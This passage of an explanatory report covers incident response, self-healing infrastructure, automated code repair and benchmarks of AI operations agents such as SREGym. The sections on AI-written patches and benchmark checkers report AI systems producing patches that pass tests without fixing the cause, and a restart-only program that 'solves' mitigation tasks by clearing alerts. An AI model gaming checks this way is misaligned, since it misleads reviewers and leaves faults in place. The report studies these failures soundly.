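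Incidents that end by themselves complicate any trial of self-repair. They made up 7.9% and 19.7% of the two Microsoft samples, and over 40% in *Incidents*, one practitioner's tally. In that tally, these incidents ended after people had joined a call and started to investigate. Such incidents rarely get a written review, so published counts probably understate them. An AI agent that did nothing would appear to resolve them all, so to measure what an agent adds, a company would need to compare the incidents it handled with similar ones it left alone.

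### Why the average time to restore misleads

Most failures are fairly short and a few are extremely long. Rutkowski's figures, converted here from minutes to hours, show the pattern for the main causes:

| Cause | Median | Mean | One in 20 lasted longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting or faulty deployment | 1.9 | 8.6 | 25.1 |
| Infrastructure failure | 2.3 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| Failure of an outside service | 2.6 | 12.0 | 32.8 |
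| Lack of capacity | 2.7 | 9.0 | 25.2 |
| Software bug | 3.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 |

Half of the failures caused by software bugs ended within 3.6 hours, but the average duration was almost a day. A manager who planned for the average would therefore overestimate how long most incidents last.

If a service fails ten times in a year, nine times for 30 minutes and once for 20 hours, the average failure lasts 2 hours 27 minutes, though none of the ten was close to that length. Without the long failure, the average would have been 30 minutes. If the following year happened to bring only 30-minute failures, the company could report an 80% improvement through luck alone.

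Averaging more failures reduces the error only slowly. Suppose the durations have the median and mean in the first row of the table, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, a common model for such data. The standard error of the average would then be about 43% for 100 failures and about 14% for 1,000. Few companies have enough serious failures to tell from the average whether a new tool has made recovery 20% faster. In *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) drew a similar conclusion about the unreliability of the average from a database of nearly 2,000 public reports by 660 organisations. Rutkowski used a later, larger version of that database.

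The average is the right quantity for the availability formula because long failures account for much of the downtime. But it is a poor guide to a typical incident and to whether engineers are getting better. For those purposes, medians and percentiles, reported alongside total downtime, are more informative.

Public reports also give a distorted picture of how long outages last. Only 55% of the outages that Uptime found in the news ended within 12 hours, whereas the median in Rutkowski's data was under four hours for each of the main causes. Journalists notice long outages, while companies that publish routine reports also record short ones. Uptime rates the accuracy of its public data as "poor". Companies also differ in how much they disclose. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) assembled 950 public reports to test language models. They considered nine providers and rejected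 three because most of their reports contained too little about causes and remedies. They left out AWS because it had published only 17 reports, though they praised the quality. Even with Microsoft's internal records, Ghosh and colleagues dropped about 35% of incidents because those incidents had no complete review.

The largest gap is the failures that automatic safeguards handle before anyone opens an incident, and better self-repair would widen it. Suppose the service in the example installs a program that ends the nine short failures instantly. The program handles 90% of the failures but cuts downtime by only 18%, from 24.5 hours to 20. If the company then stops recording those nine as incidents, its average time to restore rises from 2 hours 27 minutes to 20 hours, even though its customers get better service.

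## Studies of engineers diagnosing live failures

Incident counts leave out how engineers chose the action that restored service. Researchers have learned some of this by watching engineers work or, more often, by reconstructing incidents afterwards from chat messages, logs and interviews. Their samples are small and come mostly from internet companies. None of these studies gave the same failure to two teams, or to a team and a program, so the results show how engineers reach a diagnosis but not how good they are at it.

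### An hour at Etsy

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, reconstructed one outage at Etsy, an online marketplace where Allspaw also worked. It happened on 4 December 2014, in the middle of the holiday shopping season. Allspaw used process tracing, a method for recovering what people knew and intended at each moment. The material included chat transcripts, records of the graphs that engineers had opened, the times of alerts and code changes, and interviews in which the engineers went back over those records. Eight engineers took part in the response. A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline:

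| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:06 p.m. | Shoppers see a generic list of popular items instead of a personalised home page |
| 1:18 | An engineer notices that the request that fills the page's sidebar has become much slower |
| 1:32 | The team traces the errors to requests for a single shop, which has closed |
| 1:36 | They find a link to that shop in a post on Etsy's blog, which the sidebar displays |
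| About 1:40 | They bring in a member of the blog team and decide to take the post down |
| 2:00 to 2:15 | They switch the sidebar back on without its blog section |

The site didn't cache errors, so every visit to the home page set off a full request for a shop that no longer existed. The engineers left the blog section off overnight while they changed the code.

The team discussed five hypotheses in that hour, and Allspaw identified four rules of thumb behind their choices. They looked first for a recent software change that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything that might contribute. They chose between directions by what came to mind most easily, usually a recent or memorably difficult failure with similar symptoms. When they changed code, they trusted a colleague's review more than automated tests, and twice they released a change before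 the tests had finished.

The first rule could not have found this fault, which surfaced because a shop had closed. The third rule saves time but may steer engineers towards failures they have already seen. Allspaw studied only one outage, so he could show that engineers use such rules but not whether the rules make them faster.

### Acting before they are sure

In *Dear researchers*, a June 2026 open letter to academics who study software, Hochstein distinguishes incident response from debugging, much as engineers distinguish mitigation from repair. During an incident, engineers will undo a change on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

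Hochstein's main example is an outage at the social network Bluesky, which Jim Calabro, an engineer there, described in *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026). Calabro got an alert on Saturday 4 April and first suspected the links to other networks, but the network monitoring looked normal. The logs showed that a server was running out of ports, the numbered endpoints it needs for connections to its cache. He spent most of the weekend looking for the cause without finding it. On Monday the flood of error messages began to overload the servers as well. They ran out of memory, restarted and failed again, and about half of Bluesky's users lost service intermittently over about eight hours.

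Calabro ended the outage on Monday by making the program pick a random local address for each connection, which gave it far more ports. Calabro said the fix was "insane but did the job". The engineers found the underlying fault two days later, on Wednesday. A new internal service was sometimes requesting 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, through the only type of request without a limit on simultaneous lookups. The engineers removed Monday's fix after repairing the fault.

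This way of working is common in the largest study. Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity*, collected 93 detailed accounts published by engineers who had diagnosed failures in live systems built on widely used open-source programs. They divided the accounts into 1,740 steps, about 19 per case. In 37% of the steps, engineers reasoned about possible causes of what they observed. In 26%, they searched logs and measurements for clues without a particular cause in mind. They collected new data in 12% and changed the running system in 11%. The remaining steps included asking experts, searching the internet, and confirming or rejecting a hypothesis.

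Engineers made just over half of their changes to running systems while they were still unsure of the cause of the failure. They restarted a component or changed a setting partly to see what would happen. In one case, they suspected that a storage service was causing delays, restarted it, saw the delays continue and ruled it out. Engineers experiment on live systems because they rarely have another option. In 89% of cases, nobody had reproduced the failure on a test system before finding the cause.

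Sruthi and colleagues found that 2.6% of such experiments, or about five of 196, had harmful consequences. In one, a program was slow because it repeatedly searched the whole cluster for suitable machines. Engineers thought it was slow because it kept waiting for a lock, so they removed the lock. The program then searched faster and overloaded the server. The true rate of harm is probably higher, because engineers tend to publish the puzzles they solved and have less reason to write about a restart that made an outage worse.

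In *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, Chan and Cooper (2020) used Google's internal records to study 20 recent incidents of varied types. They read the reports and chat transcripts and interviewed the first responders. All of the responders had started with graphs of the service's health, and they typically opened the logs only after they knew which component was broken. In one incident, an engineer limited the harm in under 20 minutes by sending traffic away from the failing locations. She then found that a new line of code was crashing the servers, rolled it back, and checked the fix by bringing the locations back into use.

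In another incident, while one on-call engineer was investigating a fall in availability from 99.9% to 91%, a second noticed that a related service was close to its quota. The second engineer tried to raise the quota but misunderstood the configuration tool and removed a server in one location instead. Error rates rose elsewhere. The second engineer thought the change was safe and didn't watch it closely, so the first had to discover it from the logs. Chan and Cooper, who were studying how to improve Google's tools, concluded that a better tool would have prevented the mistake. They may be right, but the engineer also applied an unchecked setting worldwide all at once, which is risky with any tool.

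### Surprised by their own systems

In 2017 about 20 people met in New York to compare three failures that their companies had contained. They belonged to a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University, whose researchers included David Woods and Richard Cook. The report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after a snowstorm that kept some of them there an extra night.

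In all three cases the experts discovered a dependency they hadn't known about. At one company, a system was very slow to start, and even simple commands on its main server took minutes. A program on that server recorded everything the operators typed and passed the record to a logging system, which had stalled, so every command had to wait, including those the engineers typed to diagnose the problem. The engineers switched to a backup server, but it began to slow down too. They thought of the logging system only late in the response, and stopping it fixed the problem.

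In another case, an automatic tool began installing an incompatible version of a web server program on several hundred machines. The site kept running on a handful of machines that still had the old version because their update process was broken. Each company had chosen its own case, and all three had avoided a full outage, so the workshop had no failed response to compare with these.

Researchers later traced the engineers' hypotheses in four incidents from the consortium's collection, mainly through chat logs. In one incident, search, caching and monitoring all slowed down before dawn. The engineers tried switching to another group of servers, which didn't help. Some then blamed the cache and others the network. A network engineer, who could see measurements that the others couldn't, ruled out the cache and showed that the link between two data centres was full. About an hour in, somebody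 remembered that a change earlier in the week had set the backups to use that link. The backups ran weekly, so the change had no effect until they next ran.

In a second incident, a small share of requests disappeared. The engineers suspected a recent test rule in the load balancer and removed the machines being tested, but the errors continued. They needed a network engineer with access to the load balancer to find that the new rule had revived an old one, which sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. Removing both rules stopped the errors, though nobody knew for certain why the two had interacted.

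The engineers produced many hypotheses quickly and acted on several of them with little certainty. Rejected hypotheses were often useful, because the evidence against them narrowed the search. In both incidents, the decisive evidence came from someone with access to a part of the system the first responders couldn't see.

### Three days at Roblox

Roblox, an online gaming platform with 50 million daily players, went down for 73 hours in October 2021. Roblox (2022) is unusually frank about the mistakes in the diagnosis. The trouble was in Consul, a program that Roblox's services use to find one another. Storing an entry normally took less than 300 milliseconds, but on the afternoon of 28 October it was taking two seconds.

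The engineers tried four explanations:

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A slow machine | Replace one of Consul's servers | Still slow |
| Too much traffic | Move Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores | Still two seconds |
| Too many services reconnecting at once | Cut Consul's workload to the essentials and restart | Healthy at first, slow again within ten hours |
| The larger machines had made things worse | Go back to machines of the original size | No improvement |

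Engineers from HashiCorp, the company that makes Consul, joined during the first of these attempts.

The third step was the riskiest. In the early hours of 29 October, the team decided to shut Consul down completely and reset it from a copy saved at about the time the trouble began. They knew they might lose some system settings, though no players' data, and judged that they could restore the settings by hand. They also worried that Roblox's internal services would overwhelm Consul as soon as it returned, so they blocked access to it first. The reset went well and the measurements looked good, but Consul slowed down again when they removed the block.

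After about 36 hours, the team shifted its investigation from how Roblox's services were using Consul to how Consul worked internally. Performance data pointed to a feature called streaming, which was meant to reduce Consul's workload. Roblox had extended it to a busy traffic-routing service the day before the outage. The engineers switched streaming off, and by 15:51 on 30 October, about 50 hours after the first signs of trouble, the typical storage time was back to 300 milliseconds.

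A recent change had therefore caused the failure, as Allspaw's first rule would suggest, but it had worked for almost 24 hours and so didn't seem to be the cause. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a similar scale without seeing the problem. The fourth hypothesis was also partly right. The larger machines made streaming slower, but going back to the smaller ones wasn't enough to fix the problem.

Some of Consul's servers were still slow whenever they coordinated the others. The team couldn't explain this, so they kept those servers from leading and moved on. Days later, HashiCorp traced the slowness to a storage library. Each time Consul recorded 16 kilobytes or less, the library also rewrote a 7.8-megabyte list of empty space, nearly 500 times as much data.

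Restoring the rest of the platform took another day. Several problems, including incorrect scheduling data that the reset had probably left behind, kept engineers rebuilding the caches through the night. They then readmitted randomly chosen players, about 10% at a time. Before each increase, they checked database load, cache performance and overall system stability. Everyone had access by 16:45 on 31 October.

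The actions that failed, such as replacing a machine, adding capacity and reducing load, are the ones engineers most often automate. The action that worked was easy to carry out, and a program allowed to switch off recent features one at a time might have found it sooner. But the program would have needed some basis for testing a feature that had caused no trouble for a day.

### What people supply

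The engineers in these cases supplied several things the automatic systems lacked. Some require a human, while others require only information, access or permission that humans currently hold.

Engineers who diagnose live failures rely partly on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the talk *How Your Systems Keep Running Day After Day* (IT Revolution, 2017), Allspaw described how veteran engineers in a good incident review explain things they may never have said aloud, because they assumed everybody knew them. Holding this knowledge doesn't require a human mind, and a program can recover part of it from code, past incidents and chat records. The rest is harder to transfer, because engineers don't know which of the thousands of things they remember will matter until a failure happens. Written descriptions also go out of date as the system changes.

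Engineers also use evidence from outside the telemetry. Hochstein describes combining measurements with users' complaints and the engineers' own attempts to reproduce a fault. Employees may report a problem that customers don't have, because companies often try new features on their own staff first. Some companies check Downdetector, a public website that collects complaints, to see whether their customers are affected. A program could read all of this if someone gave it access, and Sruthi and colleagues estimated that standard monitoring methods and standard data could detect 79.5% of the anomalies that engineers used. In 8% of the steps in which engineers collected more data, the information had existed during the original failure but had since been erased, often by automatic recovery, so neither a program nor a person could get it back.

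Many failures cross the boundaries between teams, so responders have to find the right people and persuade them to help. *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations* (Wettick, 2024), another Lund thesis, examined requests for help in four incidents. In all four, the responders had to bring in more people to restore the system, and they relied on experience and relationships to find them. They wanted help with diagnosis and repair, and sometimes a second opinion or an approval. One tactic was to send a colleague a "scary" graph. Laura Maguire, who studied 62 incident responses at four organisations for *The Secret Lives of SREs*, said in the Google podcast *Embracing Complexity with Christina Schulman & Dr. Laura Maguire* that knowing when and how to bring others in is a sophisticated skill.

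Much of this coordination is necessary only because knowledge and permissions are divided among people. Engineers using a program that could read every team's code and telemetry would have fewer colleagues to find. Hochstein, in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, argues that each engineer understands one part of the system and even the best struggle to combine those parts during a failure, so AI tools will struggle too. That doesn't follow, since people struggle partly because they have limited time to read and have to explain things to one another, and a program may not share those limits. Hochstein's stronger argument, from experience, is that current AI tools are sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in the output to show which, so engineers have one more uncertain signal to weigh. The letter gives no figures for this. Engineers will also still have to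 coordinate when another company owns the failing part, as HashiCorp did at Roblox, because a program can't give itself access to a supplier's systems.

Some repairs require physical access to the machines. Facebook's engineers had to enter its data centres in 2021, and after the CrowdStrike failure someone had to attend to many of the crashed computers one by one. Equipment that restarts machines remotely reduces this need, but someone still has to replace broken parts. Only 1% of the changes that Sruthi and colleagues recorded involved hardware, but they collected accounts of software systems, so they would have missed most hardware failures.

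Finally, people supply the authority to sacrifice one thing to save another. Roblox's engineers risked losing settings and shut out players who might otherwise have had a slow service. SNAFUcatchers found such sacrifices in all three of its cases, and noted that colleagues criticise these sacrifices most readily when they work, because the disaster they prevented never happened. Letting a failure continue for a while may even be the right choice because, as Maguire pointed out, it can give engineers more information for a diagnosis.

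An organisation can delegate some of these decisions to a program in advance, such as by allowing it to turn away 20% of requests to save the rest. It can't easily delegate a choice that nobody anticipated, such as whether to lose a few hours of settings for a chance of ending an outage. A program might predict the consequences as well as an engineer, but someone still has to decide how much each loss matters and answer to the people who bear it. Of everything that engineers supplied in these cases, this judgement is the one that most plausibly needs a human, and often a manager has to make it.

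### The costs of relying on people

*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook and Allspaw, 2021) describes a company that Cook and the engineer Beth Long had studied in detail. Each team had its own on-call engineer, but this arrangement failed when several complicated incidents overlapped, and the strain contributed to burnout. Eight experienced engineers and managers then volunteered to take turns supporting the first responders in serious incidents. Cook and Long described this as sharing "adaptive capacity", the ability to adjust when circumstances change.

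According to Cook and Allspaw, some incidents ended sooner, first responders felt less anxious, and other senior engineers could carry on with their own work. They give no restoration times, so the amount of time saved is unknown. But the engineer on duty, who was supposed to join only occasional incidents, usually followed all of them to be ready if needed. Members began to leave, which put the others on call more often. If a group of eight loses three members, each remaining engineer's time on call rises from six and a half weeks a year to more than ten.

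First responders also tended to call the group late or not at all. Some were too absorbed in the problem to think of calling, and others were confident they could manage, much as the British engineers waited before calling their supplier. A member of the group wrote a program that called the support engineer automatically once an incident had lasted too long or become severe enough. The delay had come entirely from human judgement, so the program could remove it without analysing the failure.

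Experts who join late can't help immediately. They need to know what happened just before the failure, what the others have tried and what resulted, since some of those attempts will have changed the system. According to SNAFUcatchers, explaining all this takes the engineers already at work away from the diagnosis, but without an explanation the newcomers are of little use. Written records don't solve the problem. Hochstein reports that a newcomer may face an overwhelming number of chat messages and a shared document that doesn't make clear what is still true.

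Engineers can also hold on to a wrong hypothesis. The first part of the summary of Allspaw's thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure*, describes two opposite errors. In cognitive fixation, people keep to one idea and disregard signs that it is wrong. In "thematic vagabonding", they jump between ideas without following any far enough. The British engineers made the first error when they ruled out a bad flight plan. The Roblox case is harder to classify because its engineers dropped each hypothesis when a test contradicted it, but their first three all concerned the machines or the load on them, and they looked inside the program only after a day and a half.

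Hiring can't quickly fix a shortage of experts, because even a very experienced newcomer has to learn the system first. SNAFUcatchers adds that experts may need regular contact with a system to be useful as soon as it fails, which resembles Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. That contact takes time from their other work. At the company that Cook and Long studied, managers eventually offered members of the support group money and credit towards promotion, excused them from their own teams' on-call duty, limited how long anyone served and set up an apprenticeship.

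## Automatic recovery already in use

At the company that Cook and Long studied, a short program automated the decision to call for help. Many programs in large services go further and restore service without calling anyone. At the very large cloud company mentioned earlier, automatic safeguards prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures.

### Restarting what has failed

The simplest of these programs is a supervisor, which starts another program and watches it. The supervisor might send a short test request, called a health check, every ten seconds. After three unanswered checks in a row, it kills the program and starts a new copy. The copy begins with clean memory, so the restart clears a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for the other, or a leak, in which a program slowly accumulates memory it no longer needs.

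Restarting works well against elusive faults, but a solid fault stops the program again at the same point, as happened with the Los Angeles flight plan at NATS. Supervisors therefore usually wait longer before each restart, and many alert an engineer if the program keeps failing.

A restart also interrupts every user of the program. In 2004 Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues at Stanford tried to reduce this disruption by restarting only the faulty part. For their paper *Microreboot*, they rebuilt an auction website so that each function, such as browsing or placing a bid, was a separate component, and they kept all important data outside the components. Then they injected faults while 500 simulated customers used the site.

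| What restarts | Average time |
|---|---|
| One component, or a group that must restart together | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process that runs it | 19.1 seconds |

A process restart caused 3,917 failed requests on average, while a microreboot caused 78. The whole site was unavailable during a process restart, but during a microreboot customers could still use the functions that didn't need the faulty component.

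The recovery program did very little diagnosis. It scored each component based on how many failed requests had passed through it, and restarted the one most likely to be at fault. If the failures continued, it restarted larger and larger parts of the system, up to the operating system, and then called a person. It also called a person if the same failure kept coming back. Starting with the smallest restart makes sense because a wrong guess loses so few requests. Fifty microreboots lose about 3,900 requests, so even if 49 of them were useless, the site would lose slightly fewer requests than with one process restart.

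Candea and colleagues tried 26 types of fault, and a microreboot was enough for 19. In four of those 19, the site worked again but people had to correct wrong database entries by hand, so the microreboot mitigated the fault without fully repairing it. These results don't show what share of real failures a microreboot would fix, because the group found no systematic study of faults in live systems of this kind and chose which faults to test on advice from people in industry. It also detected errors in these tests by comparing the site's answers with those of a second, healthy copy, which a live service seldom has.

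### Replication and failover

A restart can't bring back a machine that has burned out. For that, engineers keep copies of the data on several machines, which then have to agree on which one is in charge. The usual method is leader election. With five machines, it works like this:

1. One machine, the leader, accepts every change and sends it to the other four. A change counts as saved once three of the five have stored it.
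2. The leader also sends out a regular signal. If another machine receives no signal for a set time, it starts an election with a new, higher number and asks the rest for their votes.
3. Each machine votes once per election, and only for a machine whose records are at least as recent as its own.
4. A machine with three votes becomes the leader.

Any three of the five machines include at least one of the three that stored the latest change, so the new leader can't be missing it. An old leader that is still running but cut off from the network can't store anything on three machines, and it steps down when it receives the higher election number. The group can keep working after losing any two machines.

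The method handles machines that stop or lose contact. It copies a mistaken deletion just as it copies any other change. A slow leader can stay in charge if it still sends its signal, and at Roblox engineers had to step in to keep slow servers from leading.

Failover is simpler when the machines hold no data of their own. A load balancer sends each server regular health checks and divides the traffic of any server that fails them among the others, which need enough spare capacity to handle it. Candea and colleagues doubled the load on a cluster of two servers and restarted the process on one of them. While the other server carried the extra traffic, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds, compared with nine requests when the cluster had eight servers.

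Failover can also be the wrong choice when a smaller action would do. A microreboot with failover caused 162 failed requests, about twice as many as a microreboot alone, because the load balancer redirected customers from a server that could still have handled most of their requests.

### Turning requests away

Adding or switching machines may take too long in an overload. Load shedding keeps the service useful by immediately refusing some requests. The server tracks how many requests are waiting, or how long they have waited, and when that number exceeds a limit, it answers new requests with a short "try later" message.

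The retry storm described earlier shows why this helps. The service could handle 1,000 requests a second and received 2,800, of which 700 were new. If refusing a request takes 2% of the work of answering one, the service can answer about 963 a second and refuse the other 1,837. Because the queue stays short, the answers arrive before the customers' programs time out. The service answers more requests each second than the 700 new ones that arrive, so the number of retries shrinks until the load falls back to 700.

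Someone has to choose the limit, and Sillito and Kutomi found that engineers often learn a system's limits only by exceeding them. Someone also has to decide beforehand which requests to refuse first. A bank, for example, might refuse balance enquiries and keep accepting payments.

A customer need not see a refused request if their program retries it at the right time. Candea and colleagues had the server reply "retry after two seconds" during microreboots. Across four functions of the site, this cut the average number of failed requests from 94 to 48. Delaying the microreboot by a fifth of a second, to let requests in progress finish, cut it to nine.

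### Undoing a bad release

Many companies use a program to release new software gradually. The program installs the new version on perhaps 1% of the servers and compares their errors and response times with those of servers still running the old version. If the new version does clearly worse, the program automatically restores the old one. Otherwise it expands the release to 10% of the servers, then half, then all of them.

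The comparison needs enough traffic to be reliable. Suppose a new version doubles the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 1,000 requests, that is two failures where one would be normal, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 requests, it is 200 failures where about 100, give or take ten or so, would be normal, and that difference is large enough for the program to act on.

Automatic rollback therefore suits faults that appear often and soon after a release. Microsoft's gateway defect went undetected for more than three months, far longer than any normal trial period. Reinstalling the old program also can't undo some changes, for example if the new one has already rewritten stored data in a format the old one can't read.

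### The self-healing system

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. Its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", a general approach to this kind of automation named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a design in which each component has a manager program. In a continuous loop, the program monitors the component, analyses the data, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge about the system.

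The main example is an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system returns to the old version. Another program then uses the logs and a map of module dependencies to work out which of the three is at fault. It sends its findings to a software developer, who corrects the code.

The first half of that example is now ordinary engineering. A supervisor also runs a simple version of the whole loop. It monitors with health checks, analyzes by counting missed responses, and has restarting as its only plan. The second half, a program that can work out an unfamiliar cause from logs and dependencies, proved much harder, and AI operations agents are a new attempt at it. Even in the 2003 vision, self-healing meant matching a diagnosis to a known patch, and the system alerted a programmer when it had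 none. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control in stages, first letting the system collect information, then taking its advice, and finally letting it make lower-level decisions automatically.

### When the health signal is wrong

The mechanisms that work share three features. First, their designers knew the class of fault in advance, even if they couldn't predict the particular fault. A supervisor, for example, only has to detect that a program has stopped responding. Second, the system can safely repeat or reverse the recovery action. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, an earlier paper on the Stanford work, distinguishes whether an action is safe from whether it will succeed. Keeping data outside a component makes a restart safe to try but doesn't guarantee that it will fix the problem. Third, the recovery program has a reliable signal of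 the system's health, so it can start and stop at the right time.

Without that signal, a harmless action can become dangerous. For example, ten servers that can each handle 120 requests a second might share a load of 900, or 90 each. The health check asks a server to read one record from a database that all ten use, and the server fails the check if the read takes more than a second. If the database slows down for a minute, customers wait slightly longer, but every server is still working.

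Three servers happen to fail the check, and the load balancer removes them. The other seven each receive about 129 requests a second, which is more than they can handle. The overload slows them down, so another fails its check, and the remaining six receive 150 each. Soon no servers are left. If the load balancer had done nothing, customers would have had slow service for a minute. At Amazon in 2025, health checks likewise removed working equipment until engineers switched off automatic failover.

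A common precaution is to limit how many servers the load balancer may remove. With a limit of two, the remaining eight would each receive about 113 requests a second, and the service would survive. But the limit does harm if the signal is right and more than two servers are broken. Suppose five servers break when the load is only 500 requests a second. The five good ones could handle all of it, but the load balancer must keep three broken servers in use, so three-eighths of requests fail. Whoever sets the limit has to judge which mistake is more likely, removing good servers or keeping broken ones, and which would do more harm.

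### Repairing the code

The mechanisms described so far restore service but leave the fault in place. Automatic program repair aims to remove the fault. A repair program finds the code that is probably responsible, writes a change, tests it, and tries again if the test fails.

In 2018, Facebook used a program called SapFix to generate patches for software crashes. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* explains that SapFix worked on crashes found by an automatic testing tool before the code reached the public. For frequent crashes, it undid all or part of the change that had introduced them. For others, it tried templates drawn from engineers' past fixes, and if none fitted, it made small changes to the line that crashed. It then checked that the patched program compiled, that the crash had gone and that no new crash had appeared. SapFix could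 not install a patch without an engineer's approval. Facebook said that engineers had accepted some patches but did not say what share.

Language models widened the range of faults that a program could repair. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Organisers planted 63 security flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A patch had to prevent the crash or misbehaviour while leaving the program's functions intact.

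According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, so no single system did as well. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patched, while Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched, in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026).

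The systems that repaired software were themselves unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that the winner, from Team Atlanta, built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working, and the rivals' teams weren't allowed to intervene. The second-placed system showed no activity after the third of the final's seven phases, and the third-placed system showed none after the fourth.

The largest repair run of 2026 was on Linux, the operating system behind most cloud services. In October an OpenAI system found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the cost at $1,279 per flaw, including finding and proving it. After ten days, Linux's maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main code and were preparing fixes for another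 43. Security researchers review every patch before it goes to the maintainers, so human attention now limits the pace more than patch writing does. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that patches can be correct "with human expert-guided iteration".

### Patches that pass every test

Reviewers are still needed because a test checks only the cases somebody included. For example, the bank's program moves from 28 February to 1 March every year, even in leap years. An engineer writes tests for 2027, an ordinary year, and for the leap years 2028 and 2032. A repair program adds a rule that February has 29 days whenever the year is divisible by four. Every test passes, but the patch is wrong for 2100, which won't be a leap year. A worse patch could skip the evening run whenever the next date looks doubtful. If the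 tests check only that no payment carries a wrong date, this patch passes too, and the customers' payments never go out.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave two fairly simple AI agents the 63 planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and had two people independently review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. One kept an image library from crashing but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another created a memory leak by removing an instruction that released memory.

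Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models do better. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) dates expert-level correctness to about September 2026, citing OpenAI's Defense Factory, where users later rolled back only 0.53% of fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) notes that engineers review and test the patches before merging them. The rollback rate therefore measures the model and its reviewers together.

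Rollbacks also miss faults that nobody has noticed or that engineers correct with a further change. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI on open-source software, looked for such faults in just over 130 merged changes that people had reviewed. It found 21, or about 16%, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Sixteen of them affected how the software worked, though none broke a security protection.

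Results are worse on the hardest cases. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models of spring 2026 on six complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else, and few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Because the six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, the results can't establish a general failure rate, but critical systems also have difficult faults.

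Better checks help automated systems avoid submitting incorrect patches. In DARPA's final, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% for one team to 100% for another. The team with 100% filtered its patches strictly and tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several inputs that triggered the bug or had a model critique the patch.

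All these checks require an input that reliably triggers the fault. Security researchers usually have one, because they need it to prove that the flaw is real, but Sruthi and colleagues found that engineers in an outage usually don't. Without one, a repair program would have no failing test to work from and might have to install its patch on the live system to find out whether it worked.

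## Controlled tests of AI agents that diagnose and repair

Engineers facing an unfamiliar failure often have to change the live system to find out whether a fix works. Researchers now let AI operations agents try fixes on copies of real applications, where a wrong action harms nobody. Unlike in investigation reports or studies of engineers at work, the researchers cause each failure themselves, so they know what is wrong and can give several agents the same failure.

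### How a test works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a set of 90 such tests, published in May 2026. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) A typical one runs like this:

1. The researchers start an application, such as a small social network, on a cluster of machines. A program sends it a steady stream of requests, as users would.
2. They inject a fault. They might change the port number of the service that looks up users, so that other services can no longer reach it.
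3. The agent can search the telemetry and run commands that inspect or change the cluster. Nobody tells it what the researchers changed.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. It then tries to restore service, and declares when it has finished.
5. A checker marks the diagnosis and tests whether the system is healthy again.

A language model marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began rather than one that failed as a result. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. An ordinary program marks the mitigation by checking whether the fault is gone and whether users' requests succeed.

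A weak checker can make an agent look much better than it is. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier test, a program that only restarted components could "solve" 8 of 18 mitigation problems, because the restarts cleared the alert without fixing the defect. They also object to fault-injection tools that create only symptoms, for example by dropping network packets, because the only real fix is then to switch off the tool, which on-call engineers never have to do.

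Some tests give the agent a recording of a past failure instead of a live system. In May 2026, the best model on one such test, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 47%. Recordings are easy to reuse and identical for every agent. But an agent working from one can't restart a component to see what happens, as engineers often do, and nobody can tell whether its repair would have worked.

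### Easy faults and hard ones

The SREGym results cover one agent built for operations work, Stratus, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In each cell below, the first percentage is for a system without background disturbances, and the second is for a system with harmless ones, such as an unrelated component that crashes and recovers by itself.

| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Service restored | Both |
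|---|---|---|---|---|
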